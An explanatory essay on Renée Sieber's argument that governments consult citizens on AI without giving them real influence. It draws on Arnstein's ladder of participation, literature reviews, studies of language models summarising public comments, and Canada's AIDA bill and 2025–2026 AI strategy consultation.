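# Renée Sieber's argument that citizens are excluded from AI policymaking

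## Sieber's claim and the theory of participation behind it

Renée Sieber is a geographer at McGill University who studies how much say ordinary people have over the technology that governments use. She argues that governments, companies and experts decide how artificial intelligence (AI) is built, bought and regulated, while the public is at most informed or invited to comment. Most of her writing on AI has co-authors, chiefly Ana Brandusescu, a researcher in the same department, so the argument is also Brandusescu's. It draws on older work on town planning, especially a 1969 article in which the American policy analyst Sherry Arnstein ranked kinds of public involvement by how much power they give citizens.

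### From maps to AI

Renée Sieber is an associate professor at McGill University in the Department of Geography, the Bieler School of Environment and the School of Computer Science (McGill University, *Renee Sieber*). She earned her doctorate at Rutgers University's planning school, in 1997 according to the Bloustein School's *Alum Renée Sieber, Ph.D. ’97 to Present Meck Memorial Lecture* (2025). Her supervisor there wanted local planners to adopt geographic information systems (GIS), software that stores and maps spatial data, but adoption was difficult at the time. The Bloustein School (2025) traces her interest in technology and civic engagement to her dissertation.

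Sieber became known for her work on public participation GIS. *Public Participation Geographic Information Systems*, her 2006 review of the field, described two uses, widening public involvement in policymaking and helping grassroots and community groups pursue their own goals. For instance, a residents' association might map the streets that flood and take the map to a planning hearing, where it would otherwise have only anecdotes to set against the city's data.

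Sieber then led Geothink, a five-year Canadian research partnership on the exchange of location data between cities and citizens. In interviews from those years, she was fairly hopeful about phones and social media, which let people who cannot get to a meeting follow city business and report problems, but she also raised most of the worries she later brought to AI. In *Part 1*, Bush quotes her warning that a city cannot rely on "harvesting" tweets or Facebook posts to learn what people think, because democracy sometimes requires people who disagree to sit in one room. She told Bloch, in *An Expert’s View on Civic Participation on the Geoweb*, that once officials call a digital channel easy, they can blame anyone who fails to use it, including people who cannot read or have no reliable connection. She also doubted that counting "likes" measures engagement.

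Sieber moved into AI gradually. She worked with the technology critic Bianca Wylie and others to compile questions for citizens to put to Sidewalk Labs, the Google sister company that planned a sensor-filled district on Toronto's waterfront (Centre for Free Expression, *Renee Sieber*). By 2018 she was working on the possible use of machine learning and AI for social justice, according to her biography for a science policy conference (CSPC, *Renee Sieber*, 2018). She also co-hosts a monthly meeting on AI for Canadian municipalities, which was in its sixth year in 2025 (Bloustein School, *Civic Engagement in an Era of Artificial Intelligence*, 2025).

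### Arnstein's ladder

Arnstein had worked on citizen participation at the US Department of Housing and Urban Development, and she wrote when federal programmes for poor neighbourhoods all promised some form of it. In *A Ladder of Citizen Participation*, Arnstein (1969) defined participation as "citizen power", a redistribution of power that lets people without it help set goals, policies and budgets. Without that redistribution, she thought, participation is an "empty ritual" that allows officials to claim they considered all sides. She arranged eight kinds of participation as rungs of a ladder, ordered by how far citizens determine the result. Many of her cases come from Model Cities, a federal programme that paid cities to plan the renewal of poor districts.

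The two lowest rungs she called nonparticipation.

- *Manipulation* (rung 1) means putting residents on committees that have no power, so as to win their support or borrow their names. In her illustration, neighbourhood representatives sign a proposal for a new service centre and discover after the ribbon-cutting that it only refers people to the same old agencies.
- *Therapy* (rung 2) treats the participants as the thing to fix. A father in Pennsylvania, whose baby died after a hospital doctor had sent them home, complained to the board of a local anti-poverty agency. The board invited him to its child-care sessions.

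Three rungs of tokenism come next. Citizens at this level can hear and speak, but nothing obliges anyone to act on what they say.

- *Informing* (rung 3) runs one way, from officials to citizens. In Providence, Rhode Island, Black representatives noticed that four of six planned playgrounds would go to the white half of a neighbourhood. An official answered with a technical account of land costs, and they gave in.
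- *Consultation* (rung 4) invites opinions through surveys, meetings and hearings. At one meeting in New Haven, Connecticut, the organisers asked 300 residents to raise their hands if they favoured a health clinic, and called this participation in planning.
- *Placation* (rung 5) gives citizens some seats or an advisory role, while officials keep the right to judge the advice.

Only the top three rungs involve a transfer of power.

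- *Partnership* (rung 6) means negotiated, shared decisions under rules that neither side can change alone. Residents in Philadelphia won five of eleven seats on the policy committee and more than $20,000 a month, part of which paid for their own planners and organisers. The city's planning agency could send no plan to the council before settling its differences with them.
- *Delegated power* (rung 7) gives citizens the dominant say over a particular plan. A residents' corporation in New Haven held eleven of twenty-one board seats and received $110,000 of a $117,000 planning grant.
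- *Citizen control* (rung 8) means that residents govern a programme outright. No Model City could qualify, since the city council always kept final approval.

Few cities reached the upper rungs. Arnstein counted about fifteen of the first 75 Model Cities that had achieved any significant sharing of power, and in all but one of those, angry residents had forced it. She did not claim much precision for the ladder, writing that there might be 150 rungs in real life and that neither officials nor the poor form a single bloc. Her abstract calls the typology "designed to be provocative", and later writers have criticised and amended it, but Sieber considers it durable. In the conference abstract *A Ladder of Citizen Participation with Artificial Intelligence*, she set out to rework it rung by rung for AI, which a city may use to engage its residents or perhaps to "dissuade, pacify or control"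 them.

That abstract links to a 2022 *Toronto Star* report as an example of a public decision on AI. The report is about 144 Toronto police officers who signed up to use Clearview AI, a facial recognition service. Suppose a city wants to buy facial recognition for its police. If the department opens an account without telling anyone, residents are not on the ladder at all.

Low on the ladder, the police chief appoints a few friendly residents to a technology panel and puts their names in the press release, or holds sessions to calm people's fears of surveillance. Residents can attend, listen and sign. On the middle rungs, the council holds a hearing and runs a survey. Residents can object that the software might misidentify people, or ask for a ban on its use at protests. They may even hold two seats on an advisory committee, but the council can still sign the contract whatever they say.

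High on the ladder, a joint board must agree on permitted uses, acceptable error rates and image retention periods before any purchase. The residents on the board have money to hire their own engineer. If they hold a majority and the authority to refuse, they can stop the purchase. Full citizen control is harder to picture for a police force. Arnstein's remark about Model Cities also applies here, because residents reach the seventh rung at best if the council keeps final say over the budget.

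### The argument in four steps

Sieber has not set out her case as a formal argument. What follows is a reconstruction, pieced together mainly from her joint work:

1. People whom public decisions on AI affect should have influence over those decisions.
2. Participation means having such influence. Going through a procedure is not enough.
3. What officials offer the public on AI is procedure without influence.
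4. So officials exclude citizens from AI policymaking even where they consult them.

The first step in Sieber's argument is clearest in *What is civic participation in artificial intelligence?*, a review of academic writing on the subject. Sieber, Brandusescu and colleagues (2024) argue there that "citizens should have a say" in how AI-based services and resources are allocated and used. Their reasons include evidence that AI amplifies bias and increases surveillance of people who already have little power.

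One objection is that citizens already have a say because they elect the council. Daniel Patrick Moynihan made a similar argument, that city councils represent the community. Arnstein answered him in 1969 with Adam Walinsky's description of Bedford-Stuyvesant, a New York district of 450,000 people that had received no urban renewal money in the programme's first fifteen years and had needed a lawsuit to get its first member of Congress. The example is a good answer for neighbourhoods that a majority can safely ignore, but it is weaker evidence that elected officials fail to represent residents in general. Someone who trusts the council could accept everything Arnstein reports and still want the council to make the final decision on the cameras.

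The second step depends partly on what "having a say" means. Sieber and colleagues choose to focus on participation that carries some political power and influence, though the phrase could also cover just speaking at a hearing. They note that other authors disagree about whether engagement should be political at all. Others define participation at least as strictly. The legal scholar Michele Gilman, whom Data & Society's *Databite No. 155* quotes, counts only measures that let the people most likely to be affected influence a system's design and deployment, "including decision-making power".

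The phrase "a degree of" power and influence fits two readings of participation. On the first, people must in fact affect the outcome, so some consultations qualify and a critic has to check them one at a time. The second requires an assurance that officials will heed what they hear, so consultation fails by definition, even when it changes the outcome. Arnstein leaned towards the second reading, although consultation did change a plan in one of her own cases. Planners in Denver assumed that poor residents needed lessons in shopping, since local storekeepers overcharged them. The residents explained that those shops also gave credit and cashed welfare cheques, and the planners dropped the lessons in favour of new credit institutions.

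On the first reading, the third step needs evidence. Sieber and colleagues complain that attention goes to "the processual without the influence", meaning to the running of a process and not to its effect on decisions. However, they were describing 121 academic articles, not governments. Researchers can neglect power even where a government shares it with citizens, and can study it closely where a government does not, so evidence about governments has to come from elsewhere. *Lost in Translation* (Aaronson and Moreno, 2025) provides some. It examined how Australia, Colombia and the United States invited comments on the risks of AI, and concluded that much of what citizens said got lost as officials turned the comments into policy.

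Sieber's argument presupposes a good deal of public consultation, so it differs from the stronger claim that nobody asks the public anything. Canada's national sprint, a 30-day public consultation in October 2025, is a counterexample to that stronger claim. Sieber does sometimes object to people being left out altogether. Before the AI Action Summit in Paris in February 2025, she was concerned that it would exclude civil society, as McGill University's *Having Tough Conversations About AI Ethics* reports, and she and her colleagues organised an unofficial symposium in the city on January 30. Some critics of Canadian policy also come close to the stronger claim. Black (2025), in *Canada Needs Independent Researchers to Get AI Policy Right*, writes that the work on the country's failed AI bill involved almost no civil society participation. But the two complaints call for different remedies,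 because inviting more people would reduce exclusion without helping those who are invited but still cannot change the decision.

### Why government, when companies build the systems

Sieber and colleagues direct these demands at government, including cities, while acknowledging that private firms make most of the software, sell it across borders and revise it constantly. They report that some authors would rather place public engagement inside the companies, which they regard as a break with public participation GIS. They argue for government because public bodies at every level can be major funders and buyers of AI, and because cities remain accountable to their residents. Toronto residents, for example, can vote in a city that might become a customer of Clearview AI, a company in which they have no vote.

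Sieber says in McGill Delve's *Is AI a public good?* that companies adopt AI to get ahead of competitors, but the stakes are different in government. If a public agency uses an algorithm to decide which children receive protective services, a mistake could lead to a child's death, and the family cannot switch to another agency. She therefore thinks some inefficiency in government is acceptable, because it gives people time to do work that affects others. This also partly answers the concern, recorded in her joint review, that public involvement cannot keep pace with AI, since delay may be worthwhile in decisions about child protection or police surveillance.

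Residents who can persuade their council can block a contract or attach conditions to it. That power matters to Sieber, who told McGill University that "we should resist certain AI systems". But residents cannot make the vendor redesign its product, and Sieber and colleagues note that when a city outsources development, involving residents in the design may need the developer's agreement. If people use a chatbot at home and no public money funds it, a government can influence it only through regulation. The dispute therefore covers both purchasing and legislation. Brandusescu and Sieber (2025) addressed legislation in *Missed opportunities in AI regulation*, which critiques Canada's proposed Artificial Intelligence and Data Act.

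## Why consultation, education and data collection fall short

Sieber's objections to what governments usually offer the public come largely from two literature reviews she and her colleagues published in 2024. Both examine how academics write about the public's role in AI.

### The two reviews

For *What is civic participation in artificial intelligence?*, Sieber and colleagues began with 77 well-cited works on AI ethics and participation. They used software to find which words tended to occur together in these texts, and chose their search terms from the results. They then searched Google Scholar, pairing technology terms such as "machine learning" with participation terms such as "citizen engagement", and got 3,533 results, or 2,656 after removing duplicates. These dated from 1969 to 2022, mostly from 2010 onwards. Two rounds of screening left 121 articles, which the team read with attention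 to power and influence and sorted into five themes.

Many of the articles treat participation as a by-product of automated services. As Sieber and colleagues describe the reasoning, AI makes city services more efficient, which improves residents' lives and makes them more satisfied with their government, and that satisfaction counts as participation. On this view, a resident who gets a parking permit in one minute instead of ten days has participated, even though nobody consulted her.

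Other articles are about participation through AI tools. In Madrid, researchers used language software to analyse comments from the city's public consultations so that officials could interpret them faster. Some authors treat participation as something to measure. An algorithmic impact assessment, a structured review of a system's likely effects, often records whether affected communities gave feedback, and Sieber and colleagues warn that scoring this may be "a mere checkbox". Authors who see participation as a way to build trust often propose teaching people about AI, as Finland does with its online course Elements of AI. Only the fifth theme, meaningful participation, ties participation to political power.

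Few of the academics whose work was reviewed challenged the authority of experts, and many seemed to regard polls and feedback as enough, though this is a finding about academics, not governments. The review covers literature only up to 2022, the year ChatGPT came out, so its claims about generative AI are mostly forecasts. Later studies have tested some of them.

The companion review, *Who are the publics engaging in AI?* (2024), drew on about 2,500 articles and examined about 100 closely. It found that authors picture the public in many different ways and often do not define it. It calls categorising publics an act of power, because the category affects what people think its members can contribute to policy or knowledge. For example, if a city wants opinions on facial recognition for its police, inviting "users" will bring in police officers, while inviting "affected communities" will bring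 in the people whom the software is most likely to misidentify, who will probably give a different answer. Sieber and colleagues think the term "stakeholders", which can mean everyone from the programmers to the neighbours, gives an appearance of inclusion while hiding who has more power.

Organisers have to choose whom to invite, so the choice is not in itself an abuse. It does more harm when they misjudge the public and nobody can correct them. *Data Publics and Datafication* (2026), a study of open data, health data and data activism projects, describes how developers design for an imagined public and then encounter the actual one.

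### Education as an answer to disagreement

Sieber and colleagues use the word technocracy for rule by experts. In a technocracy, when people without expertise demand a say, experts conclude that someone has failed to explain the policy properly, so they explain it further. The Stanford researcher Colin Garvey, quoted in Ecsite's *Catalysts of change*, argues that AI scientists who blame public concern on sensational media repeat the "deficit model", the assumption that the public objects because it lacks knowledge. Hubert (2026), in *A Day Late and a Dollar Short*, opens with a similar remark by Divya Siddarth of the Collective Intelligence Project, who thinks many people in the tech industry do not connect democracy with involving people directly in decisions, partly because they assume that people do not understand the technology.

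Some disagreement comes from ignorance. A resident may oppose a traffic camera because she thinks it recognises faces, when it only counts cars, and a short explanation could resolve her objection. Her neighbour may know exactly how the police department's facial recognition works and still not want the police to have it. If the city offers him a course on AI, it mistakes his political objection for a lack of knowledge.

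The argument is that education alone is not enough. Some authors in the joint review fear that AI will widen inequality if people do not learn about it, while others reply that information changes little unless people also get a political role. *Secondary Stakeholders in AI* (2025) tries to combine the two views in its own ladder of informedness, consent and agency, on which people who are informed and have consented still need agency.

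Teaching programmes give Sieber's argument some support. Lund and Teel (2026), in *AI Literacy*, looked at four frameworks, from the US Department of Labor, Penn State University, UNESCO, and the European Commission with the OECD. All four teach people to operate AI tools, check the output and use them responsibly, but none teaches much about taking part in governance. Lund and Teel chose this small sample to illustrate a point, though two of the four frameworks come from large international bodies.

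Sieber and colleagues also suggest that experts' calls for fairness, transparency or trust can amount to participation washing, or using the appearance of public involvement to legitimise decisions the public did not influence. This seems too broad, because a police department that publishes its software's error rates is not participation washing unless it presents the publication as public involvement.

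### Whether complexity justifies expert rule

The difficulty of understanding and discussing AI is a more serious reason to leave it to experts than the assumption that critics are ignorant. A University of Nottingham blog post asks how anyone can listen meaningfully to people inside and outside AI when the two groups do not share basic concepts. Sieber and colleagues accept much of this premise. They write that deep learning, the technique behind most current AI, is unknowable to nearly everyone, and that a system may keep changing until it no longer matches what participants expected. *The Right to AI* (Mushkani, Berard and colleagues, 2025) calls for far more public control than exists now, but it also accepts that technical oversight and legal accountability may limit participation in healthcare and criminal justice.

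Sieber does not seem to have answered this objection directly. She comes closest in an interview with McGill University, where she rejects the idea that AI is "just matrix math" and can be bad only in how it is used. She says values are "baked into" AI systems, largely because the training data carries human biases. If so, the people who build a system have already made choices that technical skill does not settle.

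Facial recognition software, for example, reports a match when two faces are similar enough, and someone has to set the threshold. With a low threshold, the police find more of the people they are looking for but also stop more innocent people. An engineer can estimate both numbers but has no special authority on how many wrongful stops are acceptable for each arrest.

That reply works only if residents can follow what the threshold does. Without technical help, a panel might approve something it has misunderstood, or rely on the vendor's engineer for every answer. Arnstein's Philadelphia residents faced a similar problem in planning, and they had money to hire their own planners. Complexity is therefore a better reason to pay for independent advice than to leave residents out.

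### Inferring what people want

Governments can also infer what citizens want from their data or behaviour instead of asking them. Sieber and colleagues call this passive participation. Their clearest example is the Swiss city of St Gallen, where researchers experimented with sensors. The researchers argued that people communicate their needs "to a certain extent" when they drive along a lit road, park a car, use water or throw out rubbish. They also thought this "idle" participation would include more people, such as foreigners and the young.

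The point about inclusion is fair, since public meetings leave out many people too. However, a sensor on a lamp post records that a car went by, but not whether the driver wanted the light. A woman who avoids the street at night because it is too dark leaves no record. People also cannot use the sensor to object to sensors. Passive participation takes away the freedom that speakers at a hearing have to choose what to raise and to refuse the question.

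Sieber accepts using such data to run services. She told McGill Delve that AI could help governments send out buses at rush hour or track water use in a drought. She objects when the data replaces the citizen's own voice, an objection that resembles her earlier warning about "harvesting" tweets.

The joint review predicted that generative AI would take this further by synthesising public sentiment in a way that eclipses opinion polls. Researchers have since used language models to stand in for absent people. *The Empty Chair* (2025) tests a tool that invents characters to raise missing perspectives in a policy discussion. According to its summary of earlier research, models predict the survey answers of some groups reasonably well, but they do worse with minority perspectives and often caricature them. Giving the model much more information about each person seems to help.

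For *DOCKET*, the largest test so far, Spangher, Peale and colleagues (2026) collected 42.3 million public comments on US federal regulations from 2016 to 2026. They then gave language models proposed rules and asked how the rules should change. Only 18 to 30% of what the models wrote matched points that people had made. Most of the models overlapped most with commenters from government (up to 68% of their claims) and least with labour unions (as low as 26%). Telling a model to answer as a particular kind of person did not remove the skew. A city that consulted such a model instead of its residents would probably get answers that overrepresent the views of government.

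### Software that sorts the comments

When people do speak for themselves, officials may receive more comments than they can read, and software can determine which ones they see. The joint review cites the political scientist Jérôme Duberry, who compared two online debates in France. The government ran the Grand Débat National, and the Gilets jaunes protest movement ran the Vrai Débat on a differently configured version of the same platform. Duberry suggested that whoever runs such a platform can shape participation through its interface and how it classifies comments. For instance, if the only categories for comments on a police camera system are cost, accuracy and privacy, a resident's comment of "do not buy this" may end up under cost. Sieber and colleagues add that software could summarise comments in a way that favours a vendor.

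Some evidence suggests that distortion occurs even where nobody intends it. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) had language models summarise 1,000 opinions from people in the United States on each of two questions, one about tariffs and one about how AI changes life. Every model's summaries represented opinions less well when the participants had said they thought their view was a minority one. The study covered only two questions, but the result is worrying for consultations on AI, where the people most at risk from a system may be few.

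However, officials working without software rarely read everything either. The US Federal Communications Commission received about 25 million comments on a single internet regulation in 2017, many from mass campaigns, according to Spangher and colleagues. Human staff also summarise and leave things out. Showing that software makes matters worse would require comparing it with staff working on the same comments, and the joint review contains no such comparison. Sieber's own team used software to choose search terms for a literature too large to read, and then read the final articles themselves.

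Lüning, Kocsis and de Lera, in *Human Centered AI for Democracy*, are more hopeful about these tools, and cite the joint review for AI's potential to make democracy more inclusive and responsive. The review does mention benefits, such as automated translation at council meetings, but its conclusions are much more sceptical than that citation suggests. Reboot Democracy's *Democracy's Compression Problem* takes a position in between. It accepts that governments will use AI to listen to large numbers of people, but says they should be able to trace each summary back to the original comments, and the people represented should be able to contest it. These conditions would address much of Sieber's worry about sorting. They would also be useful in Canada, where the federal innovation department has used language models on public comments about AI.

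### When consultation changes a decision

Accurate summaries would not answer the complaint that consultation itself leaves the decision with whoever already held it. *The urban right to AI* (2026) makes the same complaint, and places surveys, one-off consultations and transparency reports in the tokenistic middle of Arnstein's ladder unless they come with "enforceable rights of influence". Mushkani and colleagues put traditional AI practice at informing or consultation "at best", but they cite Sieber's work for this, so it is not independent support.

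Consultation sometimes changes a government's position. When the UK government consulted on AI and copyright, it said it preferred to let AI developers use copyright works unless the owners opted out. More than 10,000 people responded and just 3% backed that option, according to Computer Weekly's *UK government puts brakes on opt-out copyright exemption for AI* (2026). In March 2026 the technology secretary, Liz Kendall, said the government no longer had a preferred option.

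The replies were not the only cause. Slaughter and May's *UK government opts out of its previously preferred proposal on copyright* (2026) describes a compromise between the two Houses of Parliament that required the government to publish an economic assessment and a report by that date. Respondents also got only part of what they wanted, since 88% of those who used the online survey favoured stronger copyright, and the government dropped its own preference without adopting theirs. DLA Piper (2026) reports that the government also remarked that many of the replies came from creators and the creative industries. That is a reasonable remark, because people who choose to respond are not a random sample. But the government can decide whether to treat the 88% as the public or as an interest group, which is an example of what the companion review means by an act of power.

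Evidence from US rulemaking covers far more decisions, most of them unrelated to AI. Federal agencies publish draft regulations and invite comments. Spangher and colleagues used language models to match the comments to changes in the final text. Where an agency had modified a provision, it used the wording of 10.8% of the matching comments and addressed the substance of another 11.8% in its own words. For newly added provisions, the figures were 26% and 32%.

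These percentages leave out provisions that agencies did not change, which were about half of the proposed provisions in the rules that Spangher and colleagues could compare. Similar wording does not prove that a comment caused a change, and the commenters include companies and law firms as well as ordinary citizens. Still, the percentages make it hard to argue that consultation is always empty.

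American courts read the Administrative Procedure Act, the law on how agencies make rules, as requiring agencies to respond to significant comments, and they have overturned rules that lacked an explanation. Agencies still make the final decision. A city that runs an online survey usually has no duty to respond, but Arnstein's ladder would put both processes on the same rung.

The joint review does not discuss cases like these, though its definition of participation allows for them. So Sieber can accept that consultation sometimes works and still object that citizens who respond to one have no assurance that it will.

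### Whether more control is always better

If a consultation can have real influence, it may be wrong to rank procedures only by who decides, as the ladder does. The ladder also implies that people should want to reach the top rung, citizen control. Sieber and colleagues report that Paolo Cardullo and Rob Kitchin, who adapted the ladder for "smart cities" that run on data and sensors, thought sustained citizen control was impossible with technologies like AI, because communities mobilise around social and environmental issues, and AI is not tied to any one issue. Other authors in the review, especially practitioners, insisted that bottom-up engagement was crucial.

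Citizen control may also be undesirable in some cases. The majority in a district could vote for facial recognition and point the cameras at a minority on the next street. Parents under investigation have a strong claim to be heard about an algorithm that helps decide which children get protective services, but few people would let them run it. Mushkani and colleagues conclude that participation has to fit the risks and required knowledge in each field, so a single ranking is not enough.

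In her 2023 conference abstract on reworking the ladder of citizen participation, Sieber expected AI to change how people understand the public and participation, for example when planners use software to parse social media or chatbots to collect opinions. She does not say there whether the top rung is always best, and no direct response from her on that point has been found. Her case does not depend on the answer, because she argues only that citizens should have some influence.

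*AI and Democratic Publics* raises a different problem, which affects most schemes for involving the public. It argues that scholars of AI and democracy pay too much attention to deliberation and to choosing participants by lot, and too little to enduring publics, the lasting groups that shape how people act together. A ladder of procedures has a similar limitation, because it describes what officials offer but gives little information about who can make them offer more. In the Model Cities that shared power, angry residents had nearly always made officials do so.

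## How Canada consulted the public on AI, 2022 to 2026

In 2022 the Canadian government introduced an AI law that it had drafted without consulting the public. Three years later it ran a consultation on AI that drew more than 11,000 responses. Sieber criticised both, but the consultation tests a different claim, because this time the government did ask the public and the answers may still have changed nothing.

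### A law drafted without the public

The Artificial Intelligence and Data Act (AIDA) was part of Bill C-27, a larger bill on privacy and data. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada (ISED), the federal department for industry, drafted it. AIDA would have placed duties on companies with "high-impact" AI systems, but it left most details, including which systems counted as high-impact, to later regulations.

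In *Canada's Artificial Intelligence and Data Act*, a brief to the parliamentary committee studying the bill, Brandusescu and Sieber (2023) wrote that there had been "no demonstrable public consultation" on AIDA. In 2018, ISED's minister and six advisers had held 30 roundtables, with 580 participants, on what became the Digital Charter, a set of principles on data that gave Bill C-27 its short title. Those participants could not comment on AIDA, which did not appear for another four years. Once the bill was before Parliament, ISED held more than 300 invitation-only meetings about it, only nine of which were with civil society, according to a count Brandusescu and Sieber cite in their 2025 article on AIDA.

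Critics could also respond through the committee, which accepted written briefs and heard Brandusescu as a witness. The minister proposed amendments in response to some of the criticism, but by then the public was reacting to a bill that had already been written. Objections from civil society, business and academics held up AIDA until January 2025, when the government prorogued Parliament and all pending bills died. Outsiders therefore did affect the bill, but delaying it gave them much less influence than helping to write it would have.

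### A department with two jobs

Brandusescu and Sieber trace the lack of consultation partly to ISED's mandate. The department exists to make Canadian industry more productive and competitive, and AIDA would have made it the regulator of AI companies as well. The minister would have appointed the new AI and Data Commissioner and decided the Commissioner's powers. Brandusescu and Sieber compare this to nuclear regulation in Japan, where close ties between officials and plant operators weakened the safety agency.

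They conclude that agencies with both roles "inevitably favour promotion". A single notorious failure cannot show that this is inevitable, and a department that knows an industry well may write more workable rules for it. Their argument requires only the weaker claim that officials whose job is to help companies grow will probably think of companies first when they list people to consult.

The same officials would have helped to define "high-impact". If the definition had left out software that sets delivery drivers' pay, for instance, the drivers could not have relied on those duties, however much the software affected them. The brief also objects that AIDA ignored workers' rights, including those of people abroad who filter violent material out of training data. The affected public therefore extends well beyond Canada, and even a very open Canadian consultation would be unlikely to reach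 a content moderator in Kenya.

### Shared prosperity

These complaints rest on an argument about shared prosperity, which Brandusescu and Sieber define as an equitable distribution of the benefits of innovation among all segments of society. The alternative is that one group, here the AI industry, takes most of the benefits. The idea comes from the economists Simon Johnson and Daron Acemoglu, who argue that societies have shared the gains from new technology widely only when they moved away from arrangements that served a narrow elite.

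The preamble to Bill C-27 assumed that trust would make the data economy grow, and that this growth would make the country more inclusive and prosperous. Brandusescu and Sieber reply that more data can also mean more surveillance. Surveillance earns money for advertisers and data brokers, but hardly any for the people they watch.

On this account, the distribution depends on early decisions, such as who controls data and what employers may monitor, and people who have no part in them are likely to do badly. Brandusescu gave the committee the example of striking American actors, who stopped production companies from deciding alone when to use AI. The actors could refuse to work, however, which gave them leverage that survey respondents lack.

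The link between prosperity and participation is also weaker than the brief suggests. A government could tax AI companies and share the proceeds without consulting anyone. It could also consult everyone and still let the companies keep their profits. Shared prosperity gives people a reason to want a say, but having one does not guarantee that they will be better off.

### The task force

In September 2025, Evan Solomon, the minister for AI, announced a 30-day "national sprint" to prepare a new AI strategy. Experts on a task force would consult their own networks while the public sent in comments.

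The task force had 26 members at its launch, according to the legal scholar Teresa Scassa's *Consultation on Canada's New AI Strategy*, and later grew to the 28 listed in ISED's *AI Strategy Task Force*. Scassa's *Canada's AI Strategy Consultation* recounts that the government hurriedly added a law student after Black academics protested that the task force had no Black member. According to ISED's *Engagements on Canada's next AI strategy*, the members produced 32 reports because some wrote more than one.

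Eleven of the 28 members are on the official list with a post at a company or investment firm. They include the chief AI officer of Cohere, a Toronto developer of language models, and a vice-president of the Royal Bank of Canada. Most of the rest came from universities, research bodies and business groups. The list also includes the head of the First Nations Technology Council and a researcher from the Canadian Union of Public Employees, so the government could fairly say that civil society took part. Four members, including the Cohere executive, dealt with safety and public trust.

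Sieber and Brandusescu told the *Financial Post* that the task force focused too much on industry and risked sidelining equity, accountability and wider social perspectives, according to McGill University's *McGill Geographers Weigh In on Canada's AI Task Force* (2025). Sieber (2025) also published an article on the task force and the sprint in *The Hill Times*, an Ottawa political newspaper, apparently with the communication scholar Fenwick McKelvey (2025).

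Scassa made the best-known criticism of the sprint, calling it a "mad rush to a largely predetermined conclusion". She inferred from the membership that the government already had a strategy and wanted recommendations to support it. She also worried that conversations between members and their networks would leave no records for the public to request.

### Thirty days and 26 questions

The public could answer an online survey or email comments from October 1 to October 31. The survey had 26 questions under eight headings: research and talent, adoption, commercialisation, scaling up companies, safe AI and public trust, education, infrastructure, and security. ISED wanted to learn, among other things, how to speed up safe adoption, attract investment and build trust, according to its official summary of the results, *Engagements on Canada's Next AI Strategy* (2026).

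These are all questions about how to proceed. A resident who does not want her police force to have facial recognition could still say so, probably under "safe AI and public trust", but that question was written as if she needed reassurance.

The political scientist Blair Attard-Frost argues in *Canada's new AI strategy is off to a bad start* that many of the questions required specialised knowledge. ISED received about 64,600 answers from some 11,300 participants, an average of fewer than six of the 26 questions each. This is consistent with Attard-Frost's argument, but people may also have skipped topics that did not interest them.

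An open letter went further than either scholar. Its signatories included 41 organisations and more than 120 individuals, according to the Centre for Free Expression's *CFE joins call for Carney government to implement better consultation* (2025). They wanted the deadline extended to February 2, 2026, a more representative task force and a new survey to replace one they called "deeply biased". The government did not extend the deadline. The group behind the letter said it would boycott the sprint, which presumably removed some of the government's strongest critics from the results. It later set up its own People's Consultation on AI.

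Even so, the response was large. ISED calls it the biggest public consultation in its history, and 83% of participants said they were answering as individuals. The department's web page lists information technology first among the sectors it heard from, at 35%, which can give a different impression. That is 35% of the 1,860 people who named a sector, or 645 people, and those 645 were under 6% of all participants.

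Nobody can tell how well the rest represented Canada, since fewer than a third gave their age or location. Of those who gave a location, 7.6% named Quebec, which has more than a fifth of the country's population.

### Four language models and one summary

ISED used survey software and four language models, from Cohere, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, to sort the answers by theme and sentiment. Staff then checked and refined the results. The department says this was months faster than traditional methods. The published summary also includes some of the models' text.

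Scassa reports that ISED aimed for at least 90% accuracy when it sorted answers by what people intended. If accuracy was exactly 90%, the models misclassified about 6,500 of the 64,600 free-text answers. Human readers make mistakes too, and 90% may be a good result for that many answers. But it matters more which answers were misclassified, and an overall rate does not show whether errors were more common for unusual opinions.

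Attard-Frost accepts that a consultation of this size needs some automation, but objects that ISED did not publish its prompts, its criteria or its procedure for human review, and gave respondents no chance to opt out. Attard-Frost also thinks the summary creates a "false consensus". The summary recommends both robust regulation and lighter rules for faster construction, with no indication of how many people wanted each. The law professor Michael Geist makes a similar charge in *An Illusion of Consensus* (2026). He ran the task force reports through two language models himself and got results that differed from ISED's.

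Either a model or an official who edited the text afterwards may have caused such a distortion. Scassa found an example in the summary. In the main part, respondents repeatedly ask for regulation, including strict rules for generative AI with penalties for companies that break them. But the conclusion mentions only "regulatory clarity" and streamlined frameworks, and reports general agreement on standards, audits and AI literacy. She calls this a "rather convenient consensus", close to where the government was probably heading anyway.

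Scassa points out that Geist could run his test because ISED had been unusually open. The department disclosed its use of AI and published the raw answers and the individual task force reports. Scassa thinks other departments should do the same. Anyone who doubts the summary can now reanalyse the answers, which isn't possible with most consultations.

### What the strategy adopted

The government launched its strategy, AI for All, on June 4, 2026, with a statement from Prime Minister Mark Carney (Prime Minister of Canada, 2026). In ISED's *Canada's National Artificial Intelligence Strategy*, Solomon writes that the strategy "reflects their voices", referring to the people who took part.

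Many of the government's promises match what respondents asked for, including stronger privacy law, online safety legislation, a public supercomputer and $50 million for the Canadian AI Safety Institute. But a match is weak evidence of influence if the government already wanted the same thing. BetaKit's *Ottawa releases findings from AI task force and public consultation* notes that many of the summary's main points, such as domestic computing infrastructure, echoed what Solomon and Carney had advocated before anyone responded.

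The strategy's emphasis on safety is a more plausible result of the sprint. The government first signalled an approach centred on adoption, but by the launch, protecting Canadians was the first of six pillars. However, Narcity's *National artificial intelligence strategy to be released next week, Carney says* describes a wider public shift towards concern about safety, as well as closer Canadian ties with countries that favour regulation. Either could explain the change even if the sprint had no effect.

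Respondents seem to have had less influence when they asked for something inconvenient. Some asked for strict liability, which would make companies pay for harm without proof of negligence. The strategy's listed actions include neither that nor a general AI law to replace AIDA. Since ISED did not publish how many people supported each proposal, even this comparison cannot show that the government overrode a majority.

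The strategy uses two of Sieber and Brandusescu's terms with a different emphasis, though the wording is common and may not have come from them. One pillar, "Powering AI adoption for shared prosperity", promises gains for "the many, not the few". It relies mostly on loans, tax credits and support to raise the share of businesses using AI from 12% to 60% by 2034. Sieber and Brandusescu's brief had warned that wider use of AI does not ensure that people share the gains.

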